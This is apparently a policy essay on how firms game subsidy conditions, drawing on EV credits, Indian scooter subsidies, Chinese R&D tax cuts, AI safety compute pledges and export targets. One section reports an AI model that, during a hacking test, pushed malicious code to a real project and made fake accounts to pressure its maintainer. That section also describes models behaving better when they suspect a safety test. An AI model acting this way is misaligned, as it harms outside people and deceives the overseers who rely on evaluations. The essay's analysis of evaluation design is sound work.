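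It is debatable whether this was a loophole or a concession. The economist Chad Bown explained in Marketplace's *Why more people are leasing electric vehicles in the U.S* (2023) that allies had objected to the content rules and were much happier after the Treasury's decision. Allcott and colleagues leave possible retaliation by trading partners out of their model, so their estimate doesn't include any benefit from avoiding a trade dispute. But the route was poorly targeted as a concession to allies, because it covered electric cars from any country and drivers whose incomes were too high for the purchase credit.

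Some dealers offered a "loophole within a loophole", in which the customer leased the car and bought it soon afterwards. Texas registration records suggest that few customers did this.

Allcott and colleagues simulated two ways of removing the difference between the rules for leased and purchased cars. Applying the content rules to leases would have roughly halved leasing and added about 750 jobs to an American car industry of some 850,000. Dropping the content rules for purchases would also have halved leasing and put more electric cars on the road, but eliminated about 3,500 jobs and cut the American-assembled share by nine percentage points. The simulations assume factories stay where they were in 2023, so they cannot show whether the leasing route discouraged foreign carmakers from building plants in the United States, which was much of the reason for the content rules. Congress ended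 both credits at the end of September 2025.

### Scooters without chargers

The leasing route depended on a loose definition of the buyer, but a dispute in India was over the definition of the product. The second phase of India's national FAME scheme, which ran from 2019 to 2024, gave buyers of electric vehicles a discount that the government repaid to the manufacturer. An electric scooter qualified only if its ex-factory price was at most ₹150,000 (about $1,800). Figures in the Ministry of Heavy Industries' *FAME-II/EV Subsidies Utilisation and Impact* (2026) imply an average subsidy of about ₹48,000 per two-wheeler in the year to March 2023.

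Suppose a scooter costs ₹145,000 and its charger ₹15,000. If the seller puts both on one invoice, the total of ₹160,000 is over the cap and the buyer gets no discount. Billing the charger separately brings the scooter under the cap, and the buyer gets a discount worth three times the price of the charger.

According to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Scheme for Faster Adoption and Manufacturing of (Hybrid &) Electric Vehicles* (2026), three makers sold the charger as an accessory in this way, and the ministry paid ₹14.2 billion in subsidy on the models concerned. Kumar's *Ola Electric to Ather Energy* names four makers: Ola Electric, Ather Energy, TVS and Hero MotoCorp's Vida. The Morning Context's *Govt makes Ola Electric refund buyers for EV chargers* (2023) reported that makers had also billed separately for software.

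Autocar India's *Ola, Ather, TVS to refund nearly Rs 300 crore to customers* reports that the government acted after an anonymous whistleblower complained. According to Business Insider India, Ather replied that no law required it to bundle a charger with a scooter. The testing agencies had certified the models as eligible.

The makers agreed to refund buyers ₹3.26 billion for the chargers and had paid ₹2.97 billion by December 2024. The auditor objected to this remedy because the scooters would not have qualified at all with the charger included. The refunds came to 23% of the subsidy, so even a maker certain of being caught could have gained, because the discount had helped it sell the scooters.

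The rules on recovering money may explain the mild outcome. The Ministry of Heavy Industries' *Indigenisation of Manufacturing Under FAME II* (2026) says that makers had to return, with interest, any subsidies obtained by misrepresentation, falsification or concealment. Billing a charger on a separate invoice is arguably none of these. A clawback, a clause that lets the government take money back, can therefore work against fraud but fail against gaming.

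The clause fitted a second group of cases better. From April 2021, subsidised scooters had to contain only Indian-made parts, apart from battery cells and the systems that manage the battery and its heat. Each maker submitted a sample vehicle and signed an undertaking. After complaints, testing agencies took vehicles apart for the ministry and found imported chargers, motor controllers, throttles and wheel rims. In 2023 the government asked seven makers to return ₹4.69 billion, according to Editorji's *Govt mulls legal action against electric two-wheeler companies for FAME II violations*.

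Later official counts are lower. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India lists five makers that had received ₹4.68 billion. Two repaid everything with interest, ₹1.91 billion in total. The other three still owed ₹2.78 billion. The Ministry of Heavy Industries removed them from the scheme and ordered a two-year ban from all its schemes, and the Serious Fraud Investigation Office opened an inquiry. In March 2026 the ministry told parliament that six makers had broken the rules and that three of them had repaid in full.

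### Comparing the remedies

**Sliding rates.** Instead of $20 at 60%, the government could pay the pump factory $1 for each percentage point of domestic content above 40%. A pump at 60% would still earn $20, but one at 52% would earn $12, so cutting the motor's price on paper would gain the factory $8 instead of $20. But each real point costs $1.50 and earns $1, so the factory would no longer buy more local parts either. To change that, the government would have to pay more than $1.50 a point. At $1.60, it would pay $32 for a 60% pump, including $19.20 for content the factory already had at 52%.

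Sliding scales also make gaming harder to see. Since 2012 American fuel-economy targets have eased smoothly as the area between a car's wheels increases. Without steps, cars don't bunch at particular sizes, but a carmaker still gains a little from every extra centimetre. Japan compromised in 2009 by using more, narrower weight steps, mostly about 120 kg wide instead of 250 kg. Ito and Sallee found bunching at nearly all of them.

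Separate tests stop a firm from using a surplus in one area to hide a gap in another. The North American car rules, for example, set a separate minimum for engines. But if firms must pass every test to receive anything, they have to weigh the combined cost of all the tests, and some will give up. The American battery credit avoided this by paying for each requirement separately. A car that met the minerals requirement but not the components one still earned $3,750, so only half the credit depended on each requirement. The government can further reduce the temptation to game each threshold by splitting the payment into smaller parts, but this adds calculations to check.

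If two programmes offer the same money for the same product, the weaker condition effectively applies to both. Before launching a programme, officials can list every other payment the product could qualify for and check whether a buyer could switch by changing the paperwork. Using one definition across programmes would close that route, but it removes some flexibility, such as the Treasury used to placate allies. An explicit exemption can provide that flexibility instead, and it lets the government name who qualifies and set an end date.

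**Related transactions.** A seller can get under a price cap by taking items out of the package, as the scooter makers did, and can reach a minimum content share by adding items, as a consortium can by adding American cooling equipment to foreign accelerators. A price cap should therefore count everything the buyer needs to use the product and buys from the same seller or its affiliates, even if it is invoiced separately. A content test should count only a stated list of items. A lease that ends in an early purchase should have to meet the conditions for a purchase. These rules need exceptions for cases such as a buyer who wants a helmet with a scooter, and drafters will always miss a few combinations.

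### When to keep a plain threshold

These complications are a good reason to use a single pass-or-fail threshold. A company deciding whether to build a motor workshop can then tell in advance whether its pumps will qualify, and so can a lender. With a sliding scale, the company's income depends on every small dispute over the score.

A plain threshold also takes less work to check than a sliding rate. If the line is 60%, an official need not decide whether a pump scores 78% or 81%, and can spend that time on the factories between 60% and 63%. Under a sliding rate, three points are worth money to every claimant, so every score needs the same care. The bunching that a threshold causes just above the line also shows auditors where to look first.

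A notch can even be the cheaper way to change behaviour. In the pump example, the factory at 52% bought eight more points of local parts when offered $20 for reaching the line, but none when offered $1 a point. This advantage holds only if the factory can't cheaply fake the last few points. A plain threshold therefore suits facts that are hard to change on paper, such as whether workers in the country wound the motor's coils, better than percentages that depend on transfer prices.

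## Requiring research or safety work

Governments ask companies to spend on research because it often benefits other firms as well as the one that pays for it, but this spending is hard to check. An inspector can take a scooter apart and find an imported motor controller, whereas the main evidence that a company spent 4% of its revenue on research is the company's own accounts. This makes it easy for the company to relabel existing spending, moving it into the category that the condition rewards.

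Suppose the pump factory has to spend 4% of its sales on research. It can raise its percentage by hiring engineers to design a better motor, or by recording the wages of the technicians who test finished pumps as "product development".

### China's lower tax rate for high-technology firms

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, measured how much of each response a real programme produced. China's InnoCom programme taxed the profits of certified high-technology firms at 15%. The ordinary rate for Chinese-owned firms was 33% before 2008, and a reform that year set it at 25% for everyone. To qualify, a firm had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research. That share was 5% for all firms until the reform made it depend on size:

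| Annual sales | Required research share |
|---|---|
| Under 50 million yuan (about $7.75 million) | 6% |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% |
| Over 200 million yuan (about $30 million) | 3% |

Firms also needed to earn 60% of their sales from high-technology products, employ enough graduates and research staff, and pass a special audit. Officials found staffing hard to verify, and firms could influence which products counted as high-technology.

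A hypothetical firm has sales of 300 million yuan, spends 6 million (2%) on research and makes a profit of 30 million. It needs to report 9 million of research spending to qualify. The amounts below are in millions of yuan and exclude later profits from the research and the risk of getting caught.

| What the firm does | Real research | Reported research | Profit before tax | Tax | Profit after tax |
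|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 6 | 6 | 30 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Adds 3 of real research | 9 | 9 | 27 | 4.05 | 22.95 |
| Adds 0.8 and relabels 2.2 | 6.8 | 9 | 29.2 | 4.38 | 24.82 |
| Relabels 3 | 6 | 9 | 30 | 4.5 | 25.5 |

The tax cut is large enough to pay for honest compliance, but relabelling is worth far more.

### What the tax returns revealed

Chen and colleagues studied the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Firms bunched at the threshold for their own size group and not at the others. Large foreign-owned firms had their own low tax rates before the reform, and began to bunch at 3% only after losing those rates. Chen and colleagues estimate that, among firms close enough to a threshold to respond, the programme raised reported research in 2011 by about 25% for large firms, 17% for medium ones and 10% for small ones.

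Chinese accounting rules made it possible to see whether the research was real. Firms record research as one kind of administrative expense, alongside office salaries, travel and equipment. A firm that relabels an office salary as research therefore lowers its other administrative expenses by the same amount. Among large firms, those other expenses dropped abruptly by 0.8% of sales at the 3% threshold, about a quarter of the research they had to report. Small and medium firms showed larger drops at their own thresholds, and no group showed a drop at another group's threshold.

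Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms had understated their sales to raise the percentage. Inventing purchases was also difficult, because the tax authority held invoices from each firm's suppliers. Some of the drop in office expenses may be legitimate, since a firm could actually cut its office budget to pay for research, or start recording research it had previously overlooked. When the researchers assumed that a quarter of the drop was legitimate, their other estimates barely changed.

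Their model of large firms puts relabelling at 24.2% of reported research on average, though one firm in ten relabelled less than about 4% and one in ten more than 42%. These percentages are shares of all the research that participating firms reported, including what they would have done without the tax cut, so relabelling's share of the increase must be larger. In the model, the median participating firm raised its real research by 16.4%. If a firm reports 100 yuan of research, about 76 yuan is real, and it would have spent about 65 of that without the tax cut. Of the 35 yuan it added on paper, 24 were relabelled and 11 were new research. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median, but it suggests that relabelling made up about two-thirds of the reported growth.

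### What the government still got

Relabelling on this scale does not by itself show that the programme failed, because real research also rose. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling a firm's research raises its productivity by about 9%. Productivity rose by 0.8% on average across all firms within reach of the threshold, including those that never joined. Whether that gain was worth the lost tax revenue depends on how much other firms learned from the research.

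If other firms learned nothing from the research, the programme reduced the country's welfare by 0.14% on the paper's measure. Nearly all of that loss came from the effort firms put into certification and relabelling. The programme breaks even if doubling average research spending raises other firms' productivity by 6.9%. Chen and colleagues cite studies that put the effect at about 20%, which would turn the loss into a gain of 0.27%. They did not measure this effect in China, so the estimated gain is less certain than the finding that firms did more research.

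The programme also has to be compared with other ways of paying for research. Many countries offer a tax credit on each additional unit of research spending, with no threshold. Chen and colleagues simulated a 20% credit and compared the tax lost with the real research gained:

| Scheme | Tax lost relative to real research gained |
|---|---|
| Credit, no relabelling | 0.15 |
| InnoCom, 24% of reported research relabelled | 2.5 |
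| Credit, 24% of reported research relabelled | 4.13 |

The credit is much cheaper if firms are honest and much more expensive if they relabel as much as they did under InnoCom. The two cost the same when firms relabel about 14% under the credit. Chen and colleagues expect more relabelling under a credit because auditors have to cover every firm that claims it, while InnoCom's auditors could concentrate on applicants. A threshold on a figure from the firm's own books can therefore be reasonable if the government has few auditors and has them check every applicant.

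In the simulations, a deeper tax cut produced more real research but also drew in less productive firms, which relabelled more. With a 6% threshold, lowering the preferential tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points.

### A share of computing for safety

A government supporting an AI developer could similarly require it to devote a share of its computing or staff to safety research. OpenAI made a similar public promise in July 2023, although no subsidy depended on it. It set up a "Superalignment" team to study how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

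Less than a year later the company disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left, after both its leaders resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to 20% and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later reported that the team received only 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

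It is hard to say exactly what OpenAI failed to deliver, because one of Kahn's sources said the company had never explained how to calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI accelerators when it makes the promise, and doubles that number every year:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total accelerator-years |
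|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original supply, every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% of the original supply, every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |
| 20% of the current supply, every year | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 300,000 |

OpenAI's words "secured to date" rule out the last row, but a listener who remembered only "20%" could easily have expected it. Even under the most generous of the other readings, the safety team's share of the company's computing falls from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. The third reading would let a company delay, because nobody could show a breach until the fourth year. Even the 1% to 2% reported by the *New Yorker* would be consistent with that reading.

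A condition can easily remove these ambiguities by naming the date on which officials count the supply, setting a minimum for each quarter, and counting in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's performance as a multiple of one Nvidia H100. Using H100-equivalents stops a company from meeting its quota with old chips.

Deciding which work counts as safety is harder. After Leike resigned, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety based on rigorous testing of models under development. Such testing can be valuable, but a company would do much of it anyway before a launch. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and easier to sell. If the condition counts both testing and this training as safety work, a developer could comply without changing anything. A company could also still meet a staff quota after disbanding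 a safety team and moving its members to product work, as long as it kept their job titles the same.

Chinese officials could detect relabelling because firms reported their other administrative expenses as well as their research. A government should likewise ask an AI developer for a breakdown of all its computing, starting at least a year before the condition takes effect. If the share for safety research then rises by ten percentage points while the share for product testing falls by ten, the developer has probably relabelled testing as safety research. If the developer rents its computing, the cloud provider's bills can confirm the total, though not what the developer used it for.

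A government can also pay for safety research directly. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced the first 60 projects of its Alignment Project, when total funding from the institute and its partners reached £27 million. A funder that chooses projects can read each proposal before it pays, so it doesn't have to infer the work's purpose from a cost category. But outside researchers may not have access to a developer's strongest models, and a condition on that developer's subsidy could require the developer to provide it.

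### Passing a safety test

A government could require a supported model to pass a safety test instead of requiring the company to do a certain amount of safety work. It would then not need to rely on the company's accounts, but the test is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would in ordinary use.

In July 2026 UK AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic. Testers asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept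 it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

The institute then replayed the episode in a simulation with no internet connection (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers stopped the record just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either asked the model about the maintainer or let it carry on. When asked after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When allowed to carry on after 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. It attacked in three of 25 samples when the researchers also added a section telling it not to.

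Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. A model could therefore pass a safety test made up of questions and fail a test of its behaviour.

The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack in the replays. It would have passed a behavioural test, but Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from the model being more aware that it might be in a safety evaluation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains why newer models behaved better. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its results.

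A model that recognises tests can meet a pass mark it should fail, even if nobody at the company intends this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of runs when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. Testers will measure an attack rate of 14% if it suspects a test in 29% of runs, but only 2% if its successor suspects one in 90% of runs. A government that allowed at most 5% would reject the first model and subsidise the second, although both would behave equally badly in real use.

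Failing a test is more informative than passing one. The institute recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, partly because some models also mention simulations in real use. A government could therefore use a failed test as a reason to withhold money or investigate, without treating a pass as proof of safety.

Better tests may reduce the problem. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built tests that the models they examined could not reliably tell from real use (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The later difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, in a different simulation, suggests that testers will have to check whether each new model can tell the difference.

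### What officials can check

If neither a spending share nor a pass mark is reliable, a government can attach conditions to actions that an outsider can witness.

**Outside evaluation and access.** The condition could require a developer to give independent evaluators the model before release. The evaluators' access matters as much as their identity. Järviniemi and colleagues needed the models' full written reasoning to detect when the models recognised a test, and they also ran the models without the filters that block hacking requests. Under their agreement with Anthropic, a few researchers on each side saw complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. The institute was also sharing the records with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review. A subsidy contract could copy all these terms and add a right to publish the findings.

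A developer's promise to monitor its own models is weaker. Järviniemi and colleagues say that Anthropic's own monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident the company analysed, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify its actions.

Outside evaluators can also cause damage. The July attack reached real people because the institute's test was connected to the internet, and Anthropic notes that this is no longer its standard practice. A government that requires outside testing needs to pay for a secure place to do it.

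**Incident reports.** UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, says the institute's security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. A condition could require a supported developer to disclose serious incidents by a fixed deadline, and to repay support if it is later found to have concealed one. Payment should never depend on having few incidents, because that would reward developers for not looking for them.

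**Published methods.** If a developer publishes how it tested a model, other researchers can look for mistakes or repeat the tests. The institute's report includes the edited summaries and the 15 kinds of justification that it judged invalid, so readers can dispute individual judgements. Evaluators should keep their current test scenarios private, since developers can train models on any that are published in advance.

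These conditions are still proxies for safety, since a company could meet all of them and still release a dangerous model. But they are harder to game because someone outside the company holds the evidence. A company can reclassify its costs on its own, but it would need the evaluator's cooperation to fake an outside evaluation.

### Companies that stay away

Developers may object that nobody will apply for support on these terms, and the Chinese programme suggests that they are partly right. Chen and colleagues estimate that 50% to 64% of the large firms that could have joined, and about 80% of the small ones, did not, despite a tax cut of ten percentage points. They attribute this to the other requirements and the cost of certification.

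The deterrent was partly useful for research. The firms that joined were 13.5% more productive than similar firms that stayed out and had better opportunities to use research, so the paperwork tended to screen out firms that would have used the money badly. Safety conditions could have the opposite effect. A developer with poor safety practices has the most to lose from opening its records, and if it is rich enough it will refuse the subsidy, so the government would be paying for openness from companies that were already fairly open.

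The size of the condition also has to match the size of the support. Suppose a government offers $10 million of computing to a developer that already spends $200 million a year on its own. Requiring 20% of all the developer's computing for safety would cost it $42 million, so it would either decline the subsidy or relabel other work as safety work. Requiring 20% of the subsidised computing would cost it $2 million, and the computing provider could keep the records. That condition is much easier to accept and to check, but it pays for only $2 million of safety work. To get a large developer to do much more, a government will have to offer more money or pass a law that applies whether or not the developer takes a subsidy.

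## Using export targets and other outside tests

Foreign customers can act as an outside check on a manufacturer, much as an independent evaluator can on an AI developer. If a government pays the pump factory only for exported pumps, the factory has to find buyers who gain nothing from its subsidy and could choose a competitor's pump. The customs office in the buyer's country also keeps its own record of the delivery.

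South Korea built much of its industrial policy around export targets in the 1960s and 1970s. Turkey subsidized exports generously in the 1980s, but some of those exports were fictitious.

### How South Korea used export targets

Park Chung-hee took power in a military coup in 1961 and made exports his first priority. *Industrial Policy in an Export-Propelled Economy* (Westphal, 1990) describes how officials published quarterly export targets for products, foreign markets and individual firms. They set up an "export situation room" next to the responsible minister's office, laid out to make likely shortfalls easy to spot. Park chaired a monthly conference where ministers, bankers and successful exporters reviewed progress.

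The government tied financial support to exports. In the late 1960s banks lent exporters working capital at 6%, while ordinary loans cost 25% to 30%. Exporters could also import materials tariff-free. The government gave the best performers extra credit and lighter tax inspections. Firms that fell short risked losing such benefits, and Rodrik (1993), in *Taking Trade Policy Seriously*, names stricter tax inspection as the most notable penalty.

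Rodrik estimates that South Korea's total export support equaled 28% of the value of exports in 1968. Westphal's account suggests a smaller benefit, because more than two-thirds of the incentives were exemptions from tariffs and taxes that other Korean firms paid. The rest came to about 8% of exports and roughly offset an overvalued currency. A firm that reported a fake export sale would therefore have collected little for it.

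For new industries, the government combined export targets with a protected home market. Suppose the pump factory sells 100 pumps a year at home for $130 each, but foreign customers will pay only $90.

| Export target | Cost per pump | Profit at home | Profit on exports | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pumps | $100 | $3,000 | −$1,000 | $2,000 |
| 400 pumps | $100 | $3,000 | −$4,000 | −$1,000 |
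| 400 pumps | $88 | $4,200 | $800 | $5,000 |

At first the factory can cover its export losses by overcharging customers at home. As the target rises, it has to cut its costs. The first row also shows why exports alone do not prove that a firm can compete. Westphal says Korean officials understood this and so kept comparing domestic prices with world prices.

One part of the system, the "wastage allowance", depended on the firms' own figures. It let exporters import extra duty-free material and sell at home whatever they did not waste. Suppose a shirt maker exports $100 of shirts, needs $52 of cloth and may import $60. If it sells the spare $8 of cloth at home for 60% more than it paid, it makes a profit of $4.80. Rodrik cites an estimate that the allowance was worth 4.6% of exports on average in 1968, and 17% to 21% for certain fabrics and footwear. Officials knew that firms resold the material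 and used the allowance as a subsidy, so the firms were not deceiving anyone. But firms lobbied for larger allowances, and a foreign customer cannot tell how much cloth a factory wasted.

### Did the targets matter?

Most firms regularly beat their export targets, which the economist Bela Balassa took as a sign that the targets had little effect. Rodrik answers that nobody could have predicted how fast exports would grow, and that firms expected penalties for falling short. In a survey he cites, about half or more of the firms said that targets had hurt their profits or diverted their sales, so the targets changed some decisions. Westphal thinks their direct effect on well-established industries was rather small.

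Rewarding exports also sends money to firms that were already strong and would have exported anyway. Westphal says the extra rewards went to unusual efforts and not simply to the largest exporters, but he gives no figures for what the firms would have done without the rewards.

The best causal evidence covers a later programme. From 1973 to 1979 the government steered cheap loans and tax breaks to steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compared these industries with the rest of manufacturing, year by year from 1967 to 1986. The comparison assumes that both groups would have followed similar paths without the programme.

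The history makes that assumption more believable. The drive began after the United States reduced its military commitment to its Asian allies and ended after Park's assassination, so neither date depended on how the industries were doing. Park chose the industries largely for defence reasons, and foreign lenders did not consider them obvious winners. In 1969 the World Bank helped block a Korean steel mill, concluding that the country had no comparative advantage in steel.

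Relative to their earlier levels, the favoured industries' output grew by over 100% more than other industries' output, and their labour productivity by over 15% more. They were also 10 percentage points more likely to achieve a comparative advantage in world markets, though some of these gains took years to appear. This is strong evidence that the whole package worked, but it does not isolate the effect of the export condition, because the government set export targets for other industries too.

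Researchers disagree about how much the drive harmed those other industries. Westphal blamed it for drawing too much labour and capital away from established exporters in the late 1970s, and for a sharp fall in export growth. Lane found no sign that it crowded out investment in the untargeted industries. Lane's evidence on capital is stronger because it follows individual industries over time, but it does not settle whether the drive drew too much labour away from exporters.

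The threats behind the targets are the hardest part to copy. Soon after the coup, Park had most of the country's leading businessmen arrested and threatened to confiscate their wealth. Rodrik reports that these events were still a fresh memory when firms accepted their first targets. He also quotes the economist Alice Amsden's argument that the state could dominate because every other group was weak: industrial workers were few, business owners depended on government money, and land reform had broken up the aristocracy. A government that faces courts, elections and an organised business lobby cannot withdraw credit as freely.

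### Exports that existed only on paper

In 1980 the Turkish government devalued the currency and began to subsidize exports heavily. To claim the subsidies, firms needed a certificate, and to get one they had to promise to export a certain amount. According to Rodrik, officials easily waived the promise. A firm that failed to export notified them and paid no penalty.

Some exporters claimed exports without shipping anything. Others shipped stones or scrap metal and declared them as industrial goods, or invoiced ordinary rugs as silk ones. One firm declared 100 times as many leather wallets as it shipped but didn't increase the declared weight to match, which exposed the fraud.

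These firms still had to show that foreign money had arrived. Celâsun and Rodrik (1989), in *Trade Regime and an Anatomy of Export Performance*, explain that the firms could present dollars bought on the black market, or money they had earlier moved abroad and then brought back, as a customer's payment. Turgut Özal, who ran the export drive, knew about the abuse, and officials had many files on suspected cases. He resisted prosecuting because he feared that the bureaucracy would frighten off honest exporters too.

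### Comparing two countries' records

Each shipment should appear twice, as an export in one country's records and as an import in the other's. The two values differ even when everyone is honest, because import values usually include freight and insurance, and the goods arrive later than they leave.

Suppose one country records $120 million of exports to a neighbour from January to March. The goods take three months to arrive, so they should appear in the neighbour's imports from that country from April to June, which total $108 million. If freight and insurance add 8%, the goods were worth $108 million ÷ 1.08 = $100 million when they left, so the exporters' declarations are 20% too high.

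Celâsun and Rodrik made these two adjustments for Turkey's trade with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and with West Germany, its largest customer in the group.

| Year | Overstatement, all OECD | Overstatement, West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | −9% | 0% |
| 1981 | 2% | 14% |
| 1982 | 11% | 23% |
| 1983 | 13% | 21% |
| 1984 | 28% | 53% |
| 1985 | 8% | 39% |

The change over time is more informative than any single figure. Turkish records of exports to West Germany were already 8% too high on average from 1975 to 1980, before the generous subsidies, so some of the German gap has another cause. The freight assumption matters less. If freight and insurance added 12% instead of 8%, the 1984 overstatement for the OECD would rise from 28% to 33%.

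Most of the Turkish export boom was real. Celâsun and Rodrik attribute 9% of the recorded increase from 1980 to 1985 to fictitious exports if the cheating happened only in trade with the OECD, and 17.5% if it was equally common elsewhere. They could not check which was true because they did not trust most other countries' trade statistics. This left a large gap, since the Middle East was buying about 42% of Turkey's exports. Similarly, Indian exporters in the 1960s overstated sales to free ports such as Hong Kong and Aden, whose records could not be used to check the claims.

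The method also doesn't identify which firms caused a gap. An auditor can use national totals to decide which products and destinations to examine, but needs the customs declaration for a firm's shipment to recover money from that firm. A gap may persist even after it is known. *The extent of trade mis-invoicing in Turkey* used the same kind of comparison and found that Turkish exporters were still overstating their sales after 1990.

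### A real customer and a false price

Chinese exporters have had a reason to understate prices instead. Countries with a value-added tax normally refund the tax exporters paid on their inputs. China refunds only part of it on many products, and the rest works as a tax on exports. A manufacturer that exports directly owes this tax on the export price. If it sells through a Chinese trading company, the tax depends on the price the trading company paid the manufacturer.

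If the unrefunded tax is 4%, a manufacturer that directly exports goods worth $100 pays $4. If it first sells the goods to a friendly trading company for a declared $67, the tax falls to $2.68. The trading company can then sell them to a genuine foreign customer for the full $100.

Liu, Shi and Ferrantino (2014), in *Tax Evasion through Trade Intermediation*, could not see these domestic prices, but they found that in 2005 trading companies handled a larger share of exports in products with a larger unrefunded tax. The pattern was stronger for products with no standard market price, which are easier to misprice. They estimate that if firms understated prices by a third, the government lost nearly $1 billion.

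The foreign customer in this scheme was independent and really paid, but officials calculated the tax from an earlier sale between two Chinese firms, which could agree on a false price and might even have the same owner. To understate the export price as well, a firm would need a foreign partner willing to pay the difference secretly, for example into an offshore account.

### What makes an outside test hard to fake

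The buyer in an export sale should be independent and spend its own money. Brazil signed export contracts, usually for ten years, with carmakers in the 1970s and 1980s, and Rodrik considers them a success because firms kept their promises. But General Motors met part of its commitment through engine sales from its Brazilian subsidiary to Opel, its German subsidiary. The exports were real and helped Brazil, but General Motors made the decision for both buyer and seller.

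Checking that goods crossed a border is not enough either. Bolivia paid an export subsidy from 1987 to 1991, and some people led the same herds of cows over the border several times, collecting the subsidy at each crossing. Kenya paid a company called Goldenberg $54 million for exports of gold and jewellery, although its supposed foreign customers either did not exist or had never heard of it.

The amount of checking a subsidy needs depends on its size. Suppose a country pays $20 for each $100 pump a factory exports. Freight costs $8 each way, and foreign currency costs 10% more on the black market. The factory could sell the same pump at home for $100.

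| How the factory fakes the export | Cost of faking |
|---|---|
| Forges the papers and buys $100 of foreign currency | $10 |
| Ships the pump out and back, and buys $100 of foreign currency | $26 |
| Sells the pump abroad for $70, invoices $100 and buys the missing $30 | $41 |

At $20, forging papers is the only profitable way to cheat, so confirming that the pump left the country would be enough. At $30, the factory would also profit by shipping the pump out and back, so officials would need the importing country's record to see whether anyone had bought it. In a country where firms can buy foreign currency freely, the 10% no longer applies and forging papers costs almost nothing.

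If a subsidy is large enough, a factory can game an export test even when it really delivers the goods abroad. In 1983, Turkish subsidies on metal products came to almost 160% of their export value. At that rate, the factory could give its pumps away abroad, buy $100 of foreign currency to pass off as the payment for each one, and still gain $42 per pump.

### What exports leave out

An export sale shows that a foreign buyer wanted the product, but not how much of its value came from the exporting country. India's phone exports grew rapidly while most of each phone's value still came from abroad. South Korea dealt with this partly by giving the makers of parts for exported goods the same incentives as the exporters, so that duty-free imports did not undercut local suppliers. It also set local content rules in some industries.

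Firms can game an export condition without faking a sale, especially if it rewards exporting a given share of output. From 1991 to 2008, China offered a lower profit tax to foreign-invested firms, and to Chinese firms in free trade zones, that exported at least 70% of their output. A firm with $60 million of exports and $40 million of home sales could qualify by exporting about $33 million more or by cutting its home sales to under $26 million.

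*Subsidies with Export Share Requirements in China* (Defever and Riaño, 2016) modelled a subsidy of this kind. In the model, the 70% rule increased exports much more than an equally expensive subsidy for all exporters, but it cut the country's real income by 1.37%, compared with 0.18% for the general subsidy. Firms sold less at home, so Chinese customers faced higher prices.

Trade law now rules out much of what South Korea did. The WTO's subsidies agreement bans support that depends on export performance, whether the condition is written down or applies only in practice. Governments may still refund tariffs on imported inputs and taxes on exported goods, up to the amount they collected.

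A condition that counted sales to any unrelated customer, at home or abroad, would keep much of the outside test without requiring exports. Officials would have to check who owned each customer and whether it was subsidized to buy. A public agency can apply the same idea to AI models by letting its own staff try them instead of relying on the developers' test scores.

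## Checking claims, paying in stages and recovering money

A foreign customer has a record of an export sale, but no customer can confirm that a firm created jobs, so officials usually start from the firm's own payroll. The firm reports how many people it employs, someone checks the list, and the government pays. If the firm doesn't create the promised jobs, the government tries to withhold the money or get it back. Foxconn's factory in Wisconsin and Tesla's in Buffalo, New York, had problems at different steps of this process.

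### Foxconn's first claims

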